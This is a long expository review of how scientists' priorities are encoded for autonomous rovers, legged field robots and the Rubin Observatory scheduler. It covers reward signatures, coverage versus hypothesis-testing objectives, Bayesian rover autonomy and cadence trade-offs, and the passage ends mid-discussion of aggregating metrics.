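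Each signature describes a class of features and how common they must be in the patch. The class is a set of intervals, such as a size above 10 cm and an albedo (the fraction of light a surface reflects) above 0.9. A rock must satisfy all of them, so a scientist who wants rocks that are either large or angular has to write two signatures. For novelty and representative sampling, scientists instead write a template that the software uses to create a signature whenever it finds a new class of feature.

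For the first test run, the scientists wrote four signatures for rocks:

| Rocks that count | Needed in the patch | Reward | Neighbour distance | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than 50 cm | more than 1 rock | 6 | 10 m | q |
| 15 to 50 cm | more than 1 rock | 2 | 10 m | q |
| High angularity | more than 50% of rocks | 8 | 10 m | q |
| Albedo above 0.9 | more than 5% of rocks | 10 | 10 m | 2q |

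The scientists gave q no value, so this example assumes 0.5 and a rover that collects three samples. Sample 1 has several large rocks, and most of its rocks are angular, so it earns 6 + 8 = 14 points. Sample 2 matches the same two signatures but earns nothing, because it is only six metres away and both signatures have already matched within 10 metres. The cap doesn't affect this result, since only one of the three samples had matched by then, and 1/3 is less than 0.5. Sample 3, 30 metres from the others, matches only the signature for medium rocks and earns 2, bringing the total to 16. If sample 3 also matched the bright-rock signature, it would earn 12 and the total would be 26.

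The value of q can matter as much as the rewards. If sample 2 were 15 metres from sample 1, it would earn the full 14 points with q at 0.5 but nothing with q at 0.3. The effect of the cap also depends on how many samples the rover collects. With q at 0.5, six samples allow three rewarded matches for each of the first three signatures, but two samples allow only one. A rover that has to stop early will therefore have chosen its samples under the wrong cap.

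The order of sampling can also change the score. Suppose three patches with large rocks lie in a line, eight metres apart. If the rover samples them from one end to the other, only the first earns 6 points, because each later patch is within 10 metres of the one before. If it samples the two ends first and then the middle, both ends earn points and the total is 12, even though the rover collects the same data.

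Rewards from different signatures add up. Smith and colleagues chose this so that scientists could edit one rule without worrying about how it interacts with the others, and they accepted that it limits what the language can express. As a result, a patch of large and angular rocks scores 14 points and outranks a patch that matches only the bright-rock signature, which scores 10. The scientists may not have intended that trade-off, since they gave brightness the highest reward.

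### Numbers the scientists could not supply

David Thompson, a member of the team, led the discussion in which the scientists wrote the signatures. The scientists said the language made sense and had trouble mostly with the numbers. They understood that they were dividing up limited capacity, but they were unsure how to set the neighbour distance and refused to give absolute caps. They asked for equal quantities (q) of some signatures and twice as much (2q) of the bright rocks. People may find it more natural to think in relative quantities, or the team may have explained the parameter badly. Nobody could compute a score until someone chose q. If q is 0.5, the cap on bright rocks is 1, which sets no limit.

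The signature for "high" angularity had no number because the team had not defined a scale before the discussion. A person can judge angularity by eye, but software would have needed a threshold.

The brightness threshold was a more serious problem. The scientists expected to find photosynthetic microbes inside pale quartz rocks, so they gave these rocks the top reward and defined them by an albedo above 0.9. As far as Smith and colleagues could determine, no rock in the area was that bright. So the function ranked patches by the size and angularity of their rocks, and the hypothesis about life did not affect the score.

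The scientists had identified quartz rocks of this kind in data from similar desert sites and had those data at hand during the discussion, but they neither measured the rocks nor offered them as examples. Scientists will notice a threshold that is too loose because it returns dull rocks. One that is too strict returns nothing, which looks the same as a desert without quartz, and the rover may drive past the borderline rocks that would have exposed the mistake. A simple safeguard would be to run every draft signature over the earlier data and count the matches, since a count of zero for the signature with the highest reward would have prompted questions.

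### Three shortened runs

The autonomy software was not ready in 2004, so a human operator took its place. The operator could look at all of Zoë's incoming images. The task was to collect the best data set according to the written priorities, with up to six samples and 300 metres of driving. The team expected a person to do better than any software it could build in the near term.

Time pressure cut all three runs short. In run A, the only one to use the four signatures, Zoë drove 200 metres and took two samples. In runs B and C, each new class of feature had equal priority, and Zoë took four samples per run. For comparison, the team also drove Zoë in a straight line at each site and took six samples at regular intervals. Smith and colleagues concluded that they could not make a meaningful quantitative comparison because there were too few runs and the procedure had been irregular.

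They thought the operator did far worse than they had expected. The preview images came from low-resolution navigation cameras that normally showed nothing beyond about ten metres, so the operator moved more or less at random and used the previews only to decide whether to sample the current spot. Stopping to look also cut the average speed to less than half that of regular sampling, which could outweigh any gain from choosing better samples.

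The team spent too little time documenting the language and training the scientists, so it could not separate faults in the language from the scientists' unfamiliarity with it. The signatures also came from a single group discussion, so they can't be used to measure agreement between experts or each expert's own consistency. There is also no later judgment of whether the scientists wanted the two samples from run A.

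### Pointing at rocks instead

Smith and colleagues suggested that examples could partly replace thresholds, which their language already allowed. A scientist could list rocks that belong to a class and rocks that don't, leave the interval blank, and let the software find the boundary that best separates them. They thought numbers suit hypothesis-driven science, in which scientists know what they are looking for before they arrive, while examples suit data-driven science, in which scientists learn what is interesting from the data. For example, nobody predicted the small mineral "blueberries" that the rover Opportunity found on Mars, which scientists consider evidence of past water. Once they were found, the natural instruction was to look for more of them.

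The distinction describes where a priority comes from, but it is a poor guide to encoding one. The signature that failed was hypothesis-driven, and Smith and colleagues use nearly the same rule, with the same albedo of 0.9, to illustrate how numerical bounds are useful. The hypothesis was about quartz and microbes and did not imply any particular albedo, so the scientists still needed real rocks to learn what value to use.

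Examples from the site help because the same cameras measure the example and the new rock under similar conditions. In *Automatic Detection and Classification of Features of Geologic Interest*, Thompson, Niekum and colleagues (2005) argue that a system should learn its targets from examples, because sensor noise and changing light make physical properties hard to extract in the field. They trained a detector to tell rocks from soil, sky and shadows, using labelled images from the foot of a hill, and tested it on 30 images from the top in which they had marked 1,078 rocks. It worked better on large rocks than on small ones. For the next step, in which a scientist's examples define a class of interesting rock, they report that the results looked reasonable but give no quantitative evaluation.

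Examples also don't set the rewards and caps, and scientists can't give examples until they have seen the target somewhere. In 2004 the scientists had seen it and still wrote a number instead of giving examples, so a facilitator may have to go through the earlier data with them to find examples.

### What the later field work changed

The team soon replaced the absolute brightness threshold with a relative one. *Data Mining During Rover Traverse* (Thompson, Smith and Wettergreen, 2005) describes a system in which a scientist could define quartz as any rock more than two standard deviations brighter than the mean. This rule adapts to the site and is much less likely to find no matches, but it can label the palest rocks as quartz at a site that has none.

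They then compared hand-set classes with automatic clusters at five stops on the way up a hill. To an untrained eye, the first three stops looked alike, while the fourth and fifth differed from them and from each other. Hand-set classes for bright and large rocks wrongly indicated a gradual change, probably because much of the variation was among rocks outside those classes. The automatic clusters matched the human description best. The comparison covered only one hill, used an informal standard, and did not include classes defined by scientists' examples. Classes that describe the terrain well also may not identify the rocks scientists want.

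Zoë had a much clearer target in another field test. In *Autonomous Rover Detection and Response Applied to the Search for Life*, Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2006) used a camera under the rover to detect the fluorescence of chlorophyll. Each stop began with a check of about 8 minutes. If the software found chlorophyll, the rover spent another 15 minutes applying dyes that reveal DNA, proteins and other biological molecules. To set the brightness threshold, the team took two images with lichens, marked which small squares contained chlorophyll, and fitted a curve that converts brightness into a probability. They then adjusted another parameter by hand until most of a set of training images fell on the correct side of the 50% threshold for a follow-up. Instead of the proportional cap, the team used a fixed quota of three follow-ups per traverse, which made the timing easier to plan.

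A remote team that included field biologists and fluorescence experts labelled the images from 24 stops and found photosynthetic organisms at eight. The rover had followed up at 11 stops, including seven of those eight. Its decisions agreed with the labels at 19 stops, or 79%, compared with 51% expected by chance (kappa is about 0.57). About 64% of its follow-ups were at stops with organisms, compared with an expected 33% if it had chosen stops at random. The experts used colour photographs and the same chlorophyll images as the software, so their labels were not fully independent of it. This is still much better evidence than the 2004 runs produced, and it supports fitting a threshold to labelled examples.

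The Atacama test offers little evidence about rewards because it had only one kind of target, so there was nothing to trade off. In presenting the test, Smith and colleagues said that autonomous follow-up can be useful when some measurements are quick and others slow, and when there is a well-defined cue. Chlorophyll fluorescence is such a cue, but geologists have no equivalent for an interesting rock.

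Thompson (2008), in *Intelligent Mapping for Autonomous Robotic Survey*, reconsidered the rewards and discounts and found them unsuitable for surveying a site. Scientists may find it unnatural to score isolated features, because a sample's value depends on its context. Fixing the neighbour distance also requires a guess about how quickly the terrain changes. Ten metres may be too short to prevent repeats on uniform ground, but long enough to exclude something new on varied ground. In surveys Thompson describes from simulated rover operations in the Atacama, scientists differed considerably over the value of sets of images, and those who gave similar rankings usually had different reasons. Some preferred wide views that would help them decide where to drive next, while others looked for unexpected features such as shadows or rock piles.

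One alternative in the thesis uses whole data sets as examples instead of single rocks. In DD-PREF, a language by desJardins, Eaton and Wagstaff, scientists assemble subsets of data they would like to receive. The software infers which attribute values they prefer, how much variety they want and how to balance the two, so nobody has to specify a value for q. Thompson objects that DD-PREF treats each attribute separately and ignores what the site contains, so a preferred set could misrepresent the site.

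Thompson's own method replaces rewards with information gain. The rover builds a statistical map as it drives and chooses the observations expected to reduce the map's uncertainty most. Scientists still choose what the rover should map, but they do not have to decide whether angular rocks are worth 8 points or 10. Thompson acknowledges that the method disregards discoveries that would invalidate the map's categories, and that it does not suit a search for one highly prized feature. The search for quartz with microbes inside was close to that kind of search. Thompson and Wettergreen (2013) still wanted a language flexible enough to describe both a search for a subtle target and a catalogue of a site's materials, though they thought experimental design could often express such goals.

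## Geoscientists' sampling objectives that change as data arrive

The objective of Thompson's mapping rover was always to reduce the uncertainty of its map, but scientists' objectives may change as they collect data. A geologist new to a site wants to see all of it, and later wants to test a particular idea about it. A group of roboticists, psychologists and geologists has studied this change in working geoscientists, first in a simulation and then in the field with a walking robot.

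### The dune task

An unexpected finding at White Sands, a field of gypsum dunes in New Mexico, prompted the simulation. The crest of a dune is dry, and the soil gets wetter towards the flat ground between dunes. From earlier research, geologists expected soil strength to rise with moisture and then level off. But when RHex, a six-legged robot, measured strength by dragging a leg through the surface, strength peaked in slightly damp soil and declined a little before levelling off.

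Wilson, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Spatially and temporally distributed data foraging decisions in disciplinary field science*, turned this into an exercise for 39 geoscientists. Each participant saw a cross-section of a dune with 22 possible sites and was given the expected pattern as a hypothesis to test. They planned where to measure and how many measurements to take at each site, up to ten, then saw simulated results one site at a time. They could change the plan or stop at any point, and at the end they accepted or rejected the hypothesis. The data followed the expected pattern for about half of the participants and RHex's for the rest.

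Of the 39 experts, 34 planned roughly evenly spaced sites, and all 39 planned the same number of measurements at every site. About 60% of a comparison group of 84 undergraduates did each. Nine experts never changed their plans, and 23 of the other 30 completed the original plan before adding anything.

*Understanding Human Dynamic Sampling Objectives to Enable Robot-assisted Scientific Decision Making* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reported an online version with 108 geoscientists. All had at least a bachelor's degree in a related field, and they had between 0 and 51 years of experience since then. The data the software gave them supported the hypothesis for 55 of them and contradicted it for the other 53. After each site, they reported how confident they were in the hypothesis or said they didn't have enough information.

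The habits reappeared in the initial plans, where 102 participants spaced their sites evenly and 92 took a constant number of measurements. About two thirds of the first group left two to four steps between sites, and about two thirds of the second took three to six measurements.

When asked in a survey afterwards to explain their choices, 71% of the geoscientists who took a constant number of measurements and 60% of those who used even spacing cited efficiency. Others mentioned prior knowledge or a statistical method, or could give no reason. To check the categories, several people independently sorted about 45% of the answers. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.85 for answers about the number of measurements and 0.62 for answers about spacing.

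"Efficiency" was a broad category that covered saving time and money, capturing the natural variability of the soil, or balancing the two. The participants also gave their reasons after the fact. Official sampling guides recommend both habits, so some participants may have followed convention and worked out a justification only when asked. Efficiency is a plausible motive, but their answers don't establish that it drove their choices.

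### Two reward functions

Liu and colleagues then looked for scoring functions, which they call reward functions, that would predict where a geoscientist goes next. One rewards coverage. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a quantity between measured points and attaches a variance to each estimate. If σ²(x) is the variance of the estimated average at site x, the information there is

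I(x) = exp(−σ²(x))

A site's information value, I, is close to 0 when almost nothing is known about the site and approaches 1 as the estimate becomes certain. The information level is the average of I over all 22 sites. The coverage reward for a site is how much one more measurement there would raise that level.

This function can account for both habits. Suppose the measurement noise has a variance of 1 and there are no useful data nearby, so the variance after n measurements is roughly 1/n. Information at the site is 0.37 after one measurement, 0.61 after two, 0.72 after three, 0.78 after four and 0.82 after five. If a measurement must add at least 0.05 to be worth taking, the fourth just qualifies, because it adds 0.06, but the fifth adds only 0.04. Even spacing follows from similar reasoning. A measurement also reduces the variance at neighbouring sites, so placing sites very close together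 wastes effort on ground that is already partly known, and placing them too far apart leaves gaps.

The other function depends on the hypothesis. The potential discrepancy at site x is

D(x) = |h(x) − m(x)|

where m(x) is the strength that the measurements so far lead one to expect, and h(x) is the strength under the hypothesis, a rising line followed by a flat one that the software fits to the same measurements. For a geoscientist who thinks the data contradict the hypothesis, the model predicts a site where D is large. For one who thinks the data support it, the model predicts a site where D is small.

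To test the functions, the researchers compared each new site that participants chose when they departed from their initial plans with up to three sites that the algorithm proposed. The score is 1 − d/22, where d is the distance between the two sites.

| Reward function | Average score, information level below 0.5 | Average score, information level above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.91 | 0.59 |
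| Discrepancy | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Coverage predicts the early departures better, while discrepancy better predicts the later ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model that switches from coverage to discrepancy at 0.5 captures the choices of most experts.

The scores measure how close the algorithm's proposed sites were to the experts' choices, not how often they matched, so they look more impressive than they are. A score of 0.92 means missing by a little under two sites on average. Two sites picked at random are about seven apart, which would score 0.67. The researchers also don't explain how they combined the scores when the algorithm proposed several sites. If they counted only the closest, three evenly spaced proposals would score about 0.92 against random choices. The differences between the columns are more informative than the high scores. Above the halfway level, the coverage function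 did worse than a random guess, so experts at that stage were apparently not choosing the least-known ground.

Comparing participants by their belief in the hypothesis supports the same conclusion without relying on the distance score. The researchers rescaled D so that 0 was the smallest discrepancy available to a participant at that moment and 1 the largest. At low information levels, believers and doubters chose sites with similar discrepancies. At high levels, the median rescaled D was 0.89 for participants with no confidence in the hypothesis and 0.38 for those with at least slight confidence.

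The analysis compares people who left their plans early with other people who left them late, so it does not directly show one person's objective changing. The two groups may differ because some planners are more cautious and others more impatient. The researchers also tested the discrepancy function on the same choices they used to develop it. Testing it on a new group of geoscientists would be stricter.

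### Why fixed weights fail

If the shift is real, a scoring function with fixed weights on coverage and discrepancy will be wrong for part of any campaign long enough to include it, even with one scientist and one question. Suppose site A scores 0.8 for coverage and 0.2 for discrepancy, and site B scores 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, B wins by 0.60 to 0.50. A geoscientist with little data would choose A for its coverage. Later, if the scores have stayed the same, a believer would choose A again because its discrepancy is small, but a doubter would choose B, so no single pair of weights fits all three choices.

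Preferential independence fails here because the trade-off between coverage and discrepancy depends on how much data has been collected and how the scientist interprets it. Making the information level and the current belief inputs to the function lets the weights change while the formula stays the same. A team that can edit its target signature between drives can make this adjustment by hand, but a robot that takes many measurements between contacts with scientists needs it built in.

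A sudden switch at 0.5 is probably too simple. Both functions predicted less well around that level, and Liu and colleagues suspect that experts there were balancing the two objectives. *Modelling Experts' Sampling Strategy to Balance Multiple Objectives During Scientific Explorations* (2024) reports that the balance depends on the information level and on whether any site with a large potential reward is available. The second factor makes weights fitted to past choices hard to interpret, because a geoscientist who keeps filling gaps may have lost interest in the hypothesis or may just have had no good place to test it.

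### Copying the experts' mistakes

All these functions are designed to predict what experts do, which is useful only if experts sample well. Of the 55 participants whose data supported the hypothesis, 49 correctly accepted it and six rejected it. Of the 53 whose data contradicted it, 31 correctly rejected it and 22 (42%) failed to.

The earlier study found the opposite pattern. Seven of the 20 experts with supporting data wrongly rejected the hypothesis, while only one of the 19 with contradicting data wrongly accepted it. Wilson and colleagues noticed that half of the eight who erred had taken two or fewer measurements per site, which made their results noisy. The online version also asked participants after every site how confident they were in the hypothesis, which may have affected how they treated it. Because the two studies' results conflict, they don't establish that geoscientists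 generally cling to the hypothesis they are given.

It is also unclear how many of the 22 errors came from sampling, because someone can collect the right data and misread them. One question in the online survey could help separate sampling errors from misreadings. It showed participants a full set of 220 measurements and asked whether the set supported the hypothesis, but Liu and colleagues don't report the answers.

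The choice of sites is a more direct concern. Liu and colleagues found that most experts tended to pick sites likely to confirm what they already believed. Those who believed the hypothesis went where they could expect the data to agree with it, and those who doubted it went where they could expect conflict. This does little harm when doubters do it, since measuring again at the largest discrepancy is a fair way to check whether it is real. But it gives believers a poor test of the hypothesis. At White Sands, the expected and actual patterns differ mainly around the peak in slightly damp soil, and a believer who avoids places of possible conflict may never measure there enough to see the difference.

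A robot that copied the believers would copy this bias. Liu and colleagues want the robot to infer what a scientist is trying to do, so that it can help or point out a problem. They say the aim is "not to replicate how humans make decisions". If a scientist kept choosing low-discrepancy sites even though the hypothesis fitted the data badly, the robot could explain why this was unwise and suggest an alternative.

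Warning the scientist works well when one is beside the robot, but less well for a rover on its own, which has nobody to warn and must still act on some scoring function. A designer could ignore the scientist's belief and, once coverage is adequate, always send the rover to the largest discrepancy. This would be less accurate at predicting where scientists who believe their hypothesis would sample, but it would test the hypothesis better.

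### A walking robot that makes suggestions

The team then had a robot propose sites to geoscientists during real fieldwork. In an early version of this work, *Human-robot teaming for real-time data foraging decisions* (2022), geoscientists stated their current objective before each suggestion. They could ask to cover the area better, to cover the range of a variable such as moisture better, or to check a possible conflict with the hypothesis. They generally rated the suggestions highly, and the amount of data and its fit to the hypothesis predicted their stated objectives reasonably well.

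*Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)* (Wilson, Nachon and colleagues, 2026) describes the later field campaigns. The four-legged robot senses the ground's resistance through its motors as it pushes a leg in, so every step can be a measurement. The geoscientist states a hypothesis about how ground strength will vary along a line and picks the first sites. After these measurements, the geoscientist reports an objective or the robot infers one from the earlier model, and the robot suggests where to measure next. The geoscientist accepts a suggestion or chooses another site, and the cycle repeats until there are enough data for a conclusion. Cognitive scientists interviewed the geoscientists in the field about why they accepted or rejected suggestions.

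At White Sands, three geoscientists each worked in a different area. Their hypothesis was that the ground would get stronger from the sheltered face of one dune across the flat to the next dune. Over nine rounds in total, they accepted a suggestion in six, and each accepted at least one. The main text does not give the reason for each of the three rejections, but the workflow distinguishes two kinds of disagreement:

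- The geoscientist shares the robot's stated objective but knows a better site for it. The way the robot calculates that objective then needs correcting.
- The geoscientist likes the site but not the robot's reason for it. The model of what the scientist wants then needs correcting, although the suggestion was accepted.

Because of the second kind, an acceptance rate can overstate how accurately the robot infers its user's objectives. The measure is also lenient because the robot could offer several sites in a round, and a geoscientist who accepted one might not have picked it unprompted. Nobody tested how often geoscientists would accept evenly spaced or random suggestions.

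None of the suggested sites that the geoscientists accepted had the highest reward for either coverage or hypothesis testing. They preferred sites that did fairly well on both, and they changed the balance as data accumulated. This fills part of the gap in the simulation, because here the same people chose repeatedly. Wilson and colleagues conclude that models with a single fixed weight do not capture how experts reason. Nine rounds with three people can't establish the right weights, but they suggest that the balance changes gradually rather than all at once. The geoscientists' choices also seem hard to reconcile with the team's statement that its algorithms accurately predicted over 90% of the sites experts chose in simulations and fieldwork. If experts never take the top-scoring site, that figure must count near misses as accurate.

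The second campaign, on the icy volcanic slopes of Mount Hood in Oregon, showed that the robot's measure of coverage did not match the geoscientist's. The ground changes abruptly between patches of ice and bare soil, and the geoscientist wanted to test whether strength was greatest in the soil-rich ice at the edge of a patch and decreased from there into the ice-free soil. This time the robot explained its suggestions in terms of the rewards behind them, which made the mismatch visible. It had learned about coverage from experts working on smooth gradients, where a measurement is worth about the same anywhere along the line. For this geoscientist, measurements were most valuable near the boundaries, and a few were enough for the uniform interior of a patch.

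Wilson and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2021, noting that evenly spaced samples worked on the dune because moisture changed gradually and the noise was well behaved. The coverage function had made even spacing a general objective, though it was a habit suited to dunes. Thompson found the same problem with a fixed neighbour distance in the Atacama.

The team corrected the mismatch by sampling along several short lines across the boundaries instead of one long line, with the robot using a slow, precise gait. The resulting map of ground strength closely followed the edges of the snow visible from the air. The researchers propose that future robots use a faster, less precise gait in the uniform areas between boundaries. They have not reported whether scientists would accept more suggestions from a revised coverage function, so the case is better evidence that explanations can reveal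 a wrong objective than that the robot can learn the right one.

### Hypotheses in place of preferences

Scientists can also give a rover their hypotheses and let it work out which measurements would help decide between them. *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration* (Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of this approach with Zoë, the rover from the Atacama tests, at two sites in Arizona and one in Utah.

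The scientists divided each site into geological units using aerial images and mineral maps. They listed six possible origins for the ground, such as deposition in water, volcanic activity or alteration by hot fluids, and gave each a starting probability in every unit. They then wrote a table linking minerals to the origins that can produce them. As Zoë drove, its software identified minerals from reflected light, looked them up in the table and used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities for the whole unit it was in. The rover then headed for the most uncertain place within 50 metres, the one with the most origins still possible.

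The objective is always to reduce uncertainty about origins, and the rover's behaviour changes as that uncertainty changes, so nobody had to specify how much coverage is worth compared with testing a hypothesis. This differs from Thompson's information gain mainly because the uncertainty is about the explanation of the terrain and not just its appearance. The rule also gives no extra weight to places that are likely to confirm the leading hypothesis.

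The trial compared three ways of working. In the human-directed scenario, five remote scientists chose every stop and studied the data before choosing the next. In the rover-directed scenario, Zoë chose its own stops, although at the Utah site it gave priority to places the scientists had suggested if they were within range. In the third scenario, scientists acting as astronauts explored the site as well, collected samples and brought them to the rover for analysis. The hourly rates for the rover in Utah were:

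| | Human-directed | Rover-directed, 50 m search | Rover-directed, 100 m search | With astronauts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectra from the mast | 12.4 | 42.9 | 92.7 | 18.5 |
| Camera images | 11.5 | 42.0 | 63.2 | 9.8 |
| Stops | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Distance (km) | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

In the astronaut scenario, breakdowns held the rover back, while the two astronauts carried on and covered 0.6 kilometres an hour. The rover's advantage over the human-directed scenario is large but unsurprising, because the rover did not have to wait for people to study the data. Noe Dobrea and colleagues measure scientific yield by the rate of data collection. Their own results show that this measure is weak, because the probabilities settled within 10 to 20 measurements and the additional data did not change the conclusions about origin. The researchers reasonably argue that more data raise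 the chance of an unexpected discovery, but the trial did not measure that chance.

The rover's conclusions are a better test, because a geologist outside the science team had surveyed the ground independently. In the starting map for Utah, hot fluids and mild metamorphism were rated the most likely origins, though several origins had similar likelihoods. After its traverse, the rover rated deposition by rivers, lakes or seas most likely in all eight units for which it reported a result, though in one of them two other origins were almost as likely. The geologist also found river and lake deposits, with some later metamorphism and soil formation. The rover had therefore moved from the scientists' initial leanings towards the right answer, which 22 of the experts in the dune study had failed to do.

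The human-directed team described the ground as sediment altered by hot fluids and then by mild metamorphism. This description was vaguer than Zoë's map about how the sediment was deposited, but it gave a sequence of events. Zoë's map could not show a sequence because it divided a single total probability among six origins. In many units it assigned 10% to 20% each to hot fluids and to soil formation or similar changes, and the researchers learned to read these smaller probabilities as signs of later alteration.

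This approach still depends on scientists' judgments about which origins to list and what to put in the mineral table. In the first season, the table linked kaolinite, a common clay mineral, to hot fluids but not to soils, where it also forms. The rover kept finding kaolinite and reporting the wrong origin. More data can make such an error worse. If a table wrongly makes a mineral three times as likely under one origin as under another, five independent finds turn even odds into 243 to 1 in favor of the first.

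Zoë was designed to contact the scientists when an observation fitted none of the hypotheses. Kaolinite did fit one, so this safeguard did not help. The scientists received data at every stop that season but did not look at the updated map. In the second season, the rover sent the map with each day's data, and the scientists could check it and send back a corrected version before the next drive.

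## One telescope scheduler for many research communities

Each rover in the previous sections worked for one science team. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has to serve more than a thousand astronomers who want different things from it. At the end of June 2026, it began a ten-year survey of the southern sky, the Legacy Survey of Space and Time, as Moskowitz (2026) reported in *Astronomers just began the largest cosmic time-lapse in history*. The survey has four official goals: to investigate dark energy and dark matter, catalogue the Solar System, map the Milky Way, and find objects that move, flare or explode. It will consist of about two million visits, in which the camera typically photographs 9.6 square degrees of sky for about 30 seconds through one of six colour filters. Nearly every visit is of some use to all four goals, but astronomers disagree about where the telescope should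 point, how soon it should return and which filter it should use.

### Choosing the next pointing

Clouds and breakdowns would soon ruin a fixed timetable. Naghib, Yoachim and colleagues (2018), in *A Framework for Telescope Schedulers*, therefore designed a scheduler that decides one step at a time. A night involves about 1,000 decisions, far too many for software to compare every possible sequence. Instead, the scheduler keeps a short summary of the current state, such as how many visits each patch has had and when the last one was. For each possible pointing, it computes the expected value of

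Φ(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + … + θₘΦₘ(x)

where x is the state after that pointing. Each Φⱼ is a basis function, which turns one consideration into a number, and θⱼ is its weight. In this version Φ is a cost, so the telescope goes wherever it is lowest. Because the calculation needs only the current state, the scheduler can resume immediately after an interruption.

Rubin Observatory's *Scheduler Overview* describes the current software as computing a reward for each possible observation and picking the highest. The reward is a weighted sum of basis functions, which typically favour short telescope movements, dark sky, and patches that are behind their planned coverage. Suppose patch A scores 0.9 for being behind, −0.6 for the long movement and −0.1 for moonlight, while patch B scores 0.5, −0.1 and −0.1 on the same measures. With all weights at 1, B wins by 0.3 to 0.2. If the weight on coverage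 is 2, A wins by 1.1 to 0.8. After the telescope visits a patch, that patch's coverage score falls, so the next calculation may favour another patch.

This is the additive value function from decision analysis, with two additions that rule out trade-offs. First, a basis function can return minus infinity, for example when a pointing is too close to the Moon, and no other advantage can outweigh that. Second, the software divides the work among several "surveys", each with its own basis functions and weights, and arranges them in tiers. It chooses the survey with the highest reward in the first tier where any survey can run, so a survey in a lower tier cannot run before then, however high its reward.

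Naghib and colleagues describe two ways to find the weights. If each step has a natural reward, such as the time saved by a short movement, the software can learn the weights as it goes. But returning to a patch within the right number of days has no such immediate reward. The other way is to simulate a stretch of observing, give the whole stretch a utility, and search for the weights that maximise it. To do this, someone has to write a formula for how well the telescope has served everyone. The observatory has instead relied on a committee that compares simulated ten-year surveys produced by different settings, so astronomers don't have to say how much a short movement is worth compared with a dark sky.

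### From white papers to simulated surveys

Under the survey's formal requirements, the main survey should cover at least 18,000 square degrees, with a median of 825 visits to each field over ten years. The requirements leave open the timing of visits, the balance of filters and the use of the remaining 10% to 20% of telescope time. *Optimization of the Observing Cadence for the Rubin Observatory Legacy Survey* (Bianco, Ivezić and colleagues, 2021) describes how the observatory asked astronomers to help decide the rest.

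In 2018, 467 authors submitted 46 white papers, using a template in which they rated properties such as image depth and the time between visits from 1 (very important) to 3 (not important). Parnell and Trainor's objection to importance weights applies to these ratings, because the rating table did not specify how far each property could vary. The template also included general questions about trade-offs. The questions for the 39 "cadence notes" in 2021 were more precise. One was whether the main survey should grow from 18,000 to 20,000 square degrees if that meant about 10% fewer visits to each field. An astronomer can answer that without having to judge how important area is in the abstract.

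Research groups also wrote metrics, which are programs that read a simulated ten-year list of visits and calculate one result, such as the fraction of near-Earth objects the survey would detect or the number of supernovae it would measure well enough for cosmology. For the cadence notes, the observatory released 173 simulated surveys that included weather, along with software for running metrics on them. An astronomer who cannot say how much a three-day gap matters can define a well-measured supernova and use the simulations to see how the gap changes the number of supernovae measured well.

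The Survey Cadence Optimization Committee (SCOC) turns this material into recommendations. When Bianco and colleagues described it, the committee had ten voting members, most from outside the observatory. Its members also acted as contacts for the eight science collaborations. The committee votes, but the observatory's director makes the final decision. To compare surveys, the committee divides each metric by its value in a reference simulation, and it generally treats changes of less than a few percent as noise.

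### Even coverage or rolling coverage

The compromise between wide and deep observing became fairly stable. The committee recommended spending 6% to 7% of the time on five small "deep drilling fields", which the telescope visits far more often than the rest of the sky. It was harder to settle how to distribute visits within the main survey.

Rubin Observatory's *Survey Cadence Optimization Committee’s Phase 3 Recommendations* (2024) sets out the dispute. If the telescope spreads its roughly 800 visits per field evenly over ten years, it returns to a field about every 4.5 nights. A rolling survey instead alternates each strip of sky between busy and quiet seasons. In the 2024 plan, a strip gets 125 visits in a busy season and 25 in a quiet one, rather than 75 in each. The telescope can return to the busy strips roughly every 2.5 nights, which helps astronomers who study supernovae and other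 short-lived events.

Cosmologists who map galaxies need even depth. The survey detects more faint galaxies where it has taken more images, so strips of uneven depth can distort measurements of how galaxies cluster. Under ordinary rolling, cosmologists would have had to discard the uneven areas from their analyses after years 4 and 7, losing about 35% of their "constraining power". This metric is one divided by the area of the region that the data allow on a plot of two numbers describing dark energy.

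A task force then designed "uniform rolling", which inserts an even season before each of these analyses. This makes the whole area usable but leaves time for only three cycles of busy and quiet seasons instead of four.

| | Even coverage | Rolling, four cycles | Uniform rolling, three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraining power lost to discarded areas, years 4 and 7 | none | about 35% | none |
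| Gain in repeat observations one to four days apart | none | about 7% per cycle, four times | about 7% per cycle, three times |

The committee put uniform rolling into its baseline plan because it solved the cosmologists' problem with limited harm to the study of short-lived events, but the committee did not commit to the strategy. An earlier report had judged the repeat observations from three cycles insufficient, and nobody had discussed the number of cycles as a choice before. Uniform rolling also has to start early in the second year, which may be impossible if the first year goes badly. The committee asked astronomers who study events lasting hours to days to measure their losses urgently.

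It also asked the observatory's data team to estimate the cost of another solution, in which extra data releases would leave out some images from the busy strips. Cosmologists would get uniform depth at years 4 and 7, and the telescope could keep all four cycles. This solution could not have come from a formula for ranking schedules, because it changes the data processing rather than the schedule.

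The figures of 35% and 7% are not enough to decide the question. The cosmologists' loss affects interim analyses, and later visits should make up much of it. An explosion that fades between visits cannot be observed later, but a 7% difference in repeat observations may change few conclusions about explosions in general. The committee had an easier decision for the dense parts of the Milky Way, where it recommended no rolling because rolling made many of the relevant metrics much worse.

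### Why no total is neutral

A simpler approach might be to let each group vote. Suppose three groups rank three plans:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmologists | Even | Rolling | Deep |
| Supernova astronomers | Rolling | Deep | Even |
| Faint-galaxy astronomers | Deep | Even | Rolling |

Two of the three groups prefer Even to Rolling, two prefer Rolling to Deep, and two prefer Deep to Even. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each group's own ranking is consistent. If a chair puts two plans to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can choose the survey by setting the order of the votes.

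The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can remove the difficulty altogether. If a rule for ranking three or more plans always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two plans only by how the groups rank those two, then it must let one group decide everything.

Metrics contain more information than rankings, since they show how much each group gains or loses. But the number of supernovae and the precision of a dark-energy measurement have different units, so an analyst has to put them on a common scale before adding them. Suppose each group has one metric, with values that match the rankings above:

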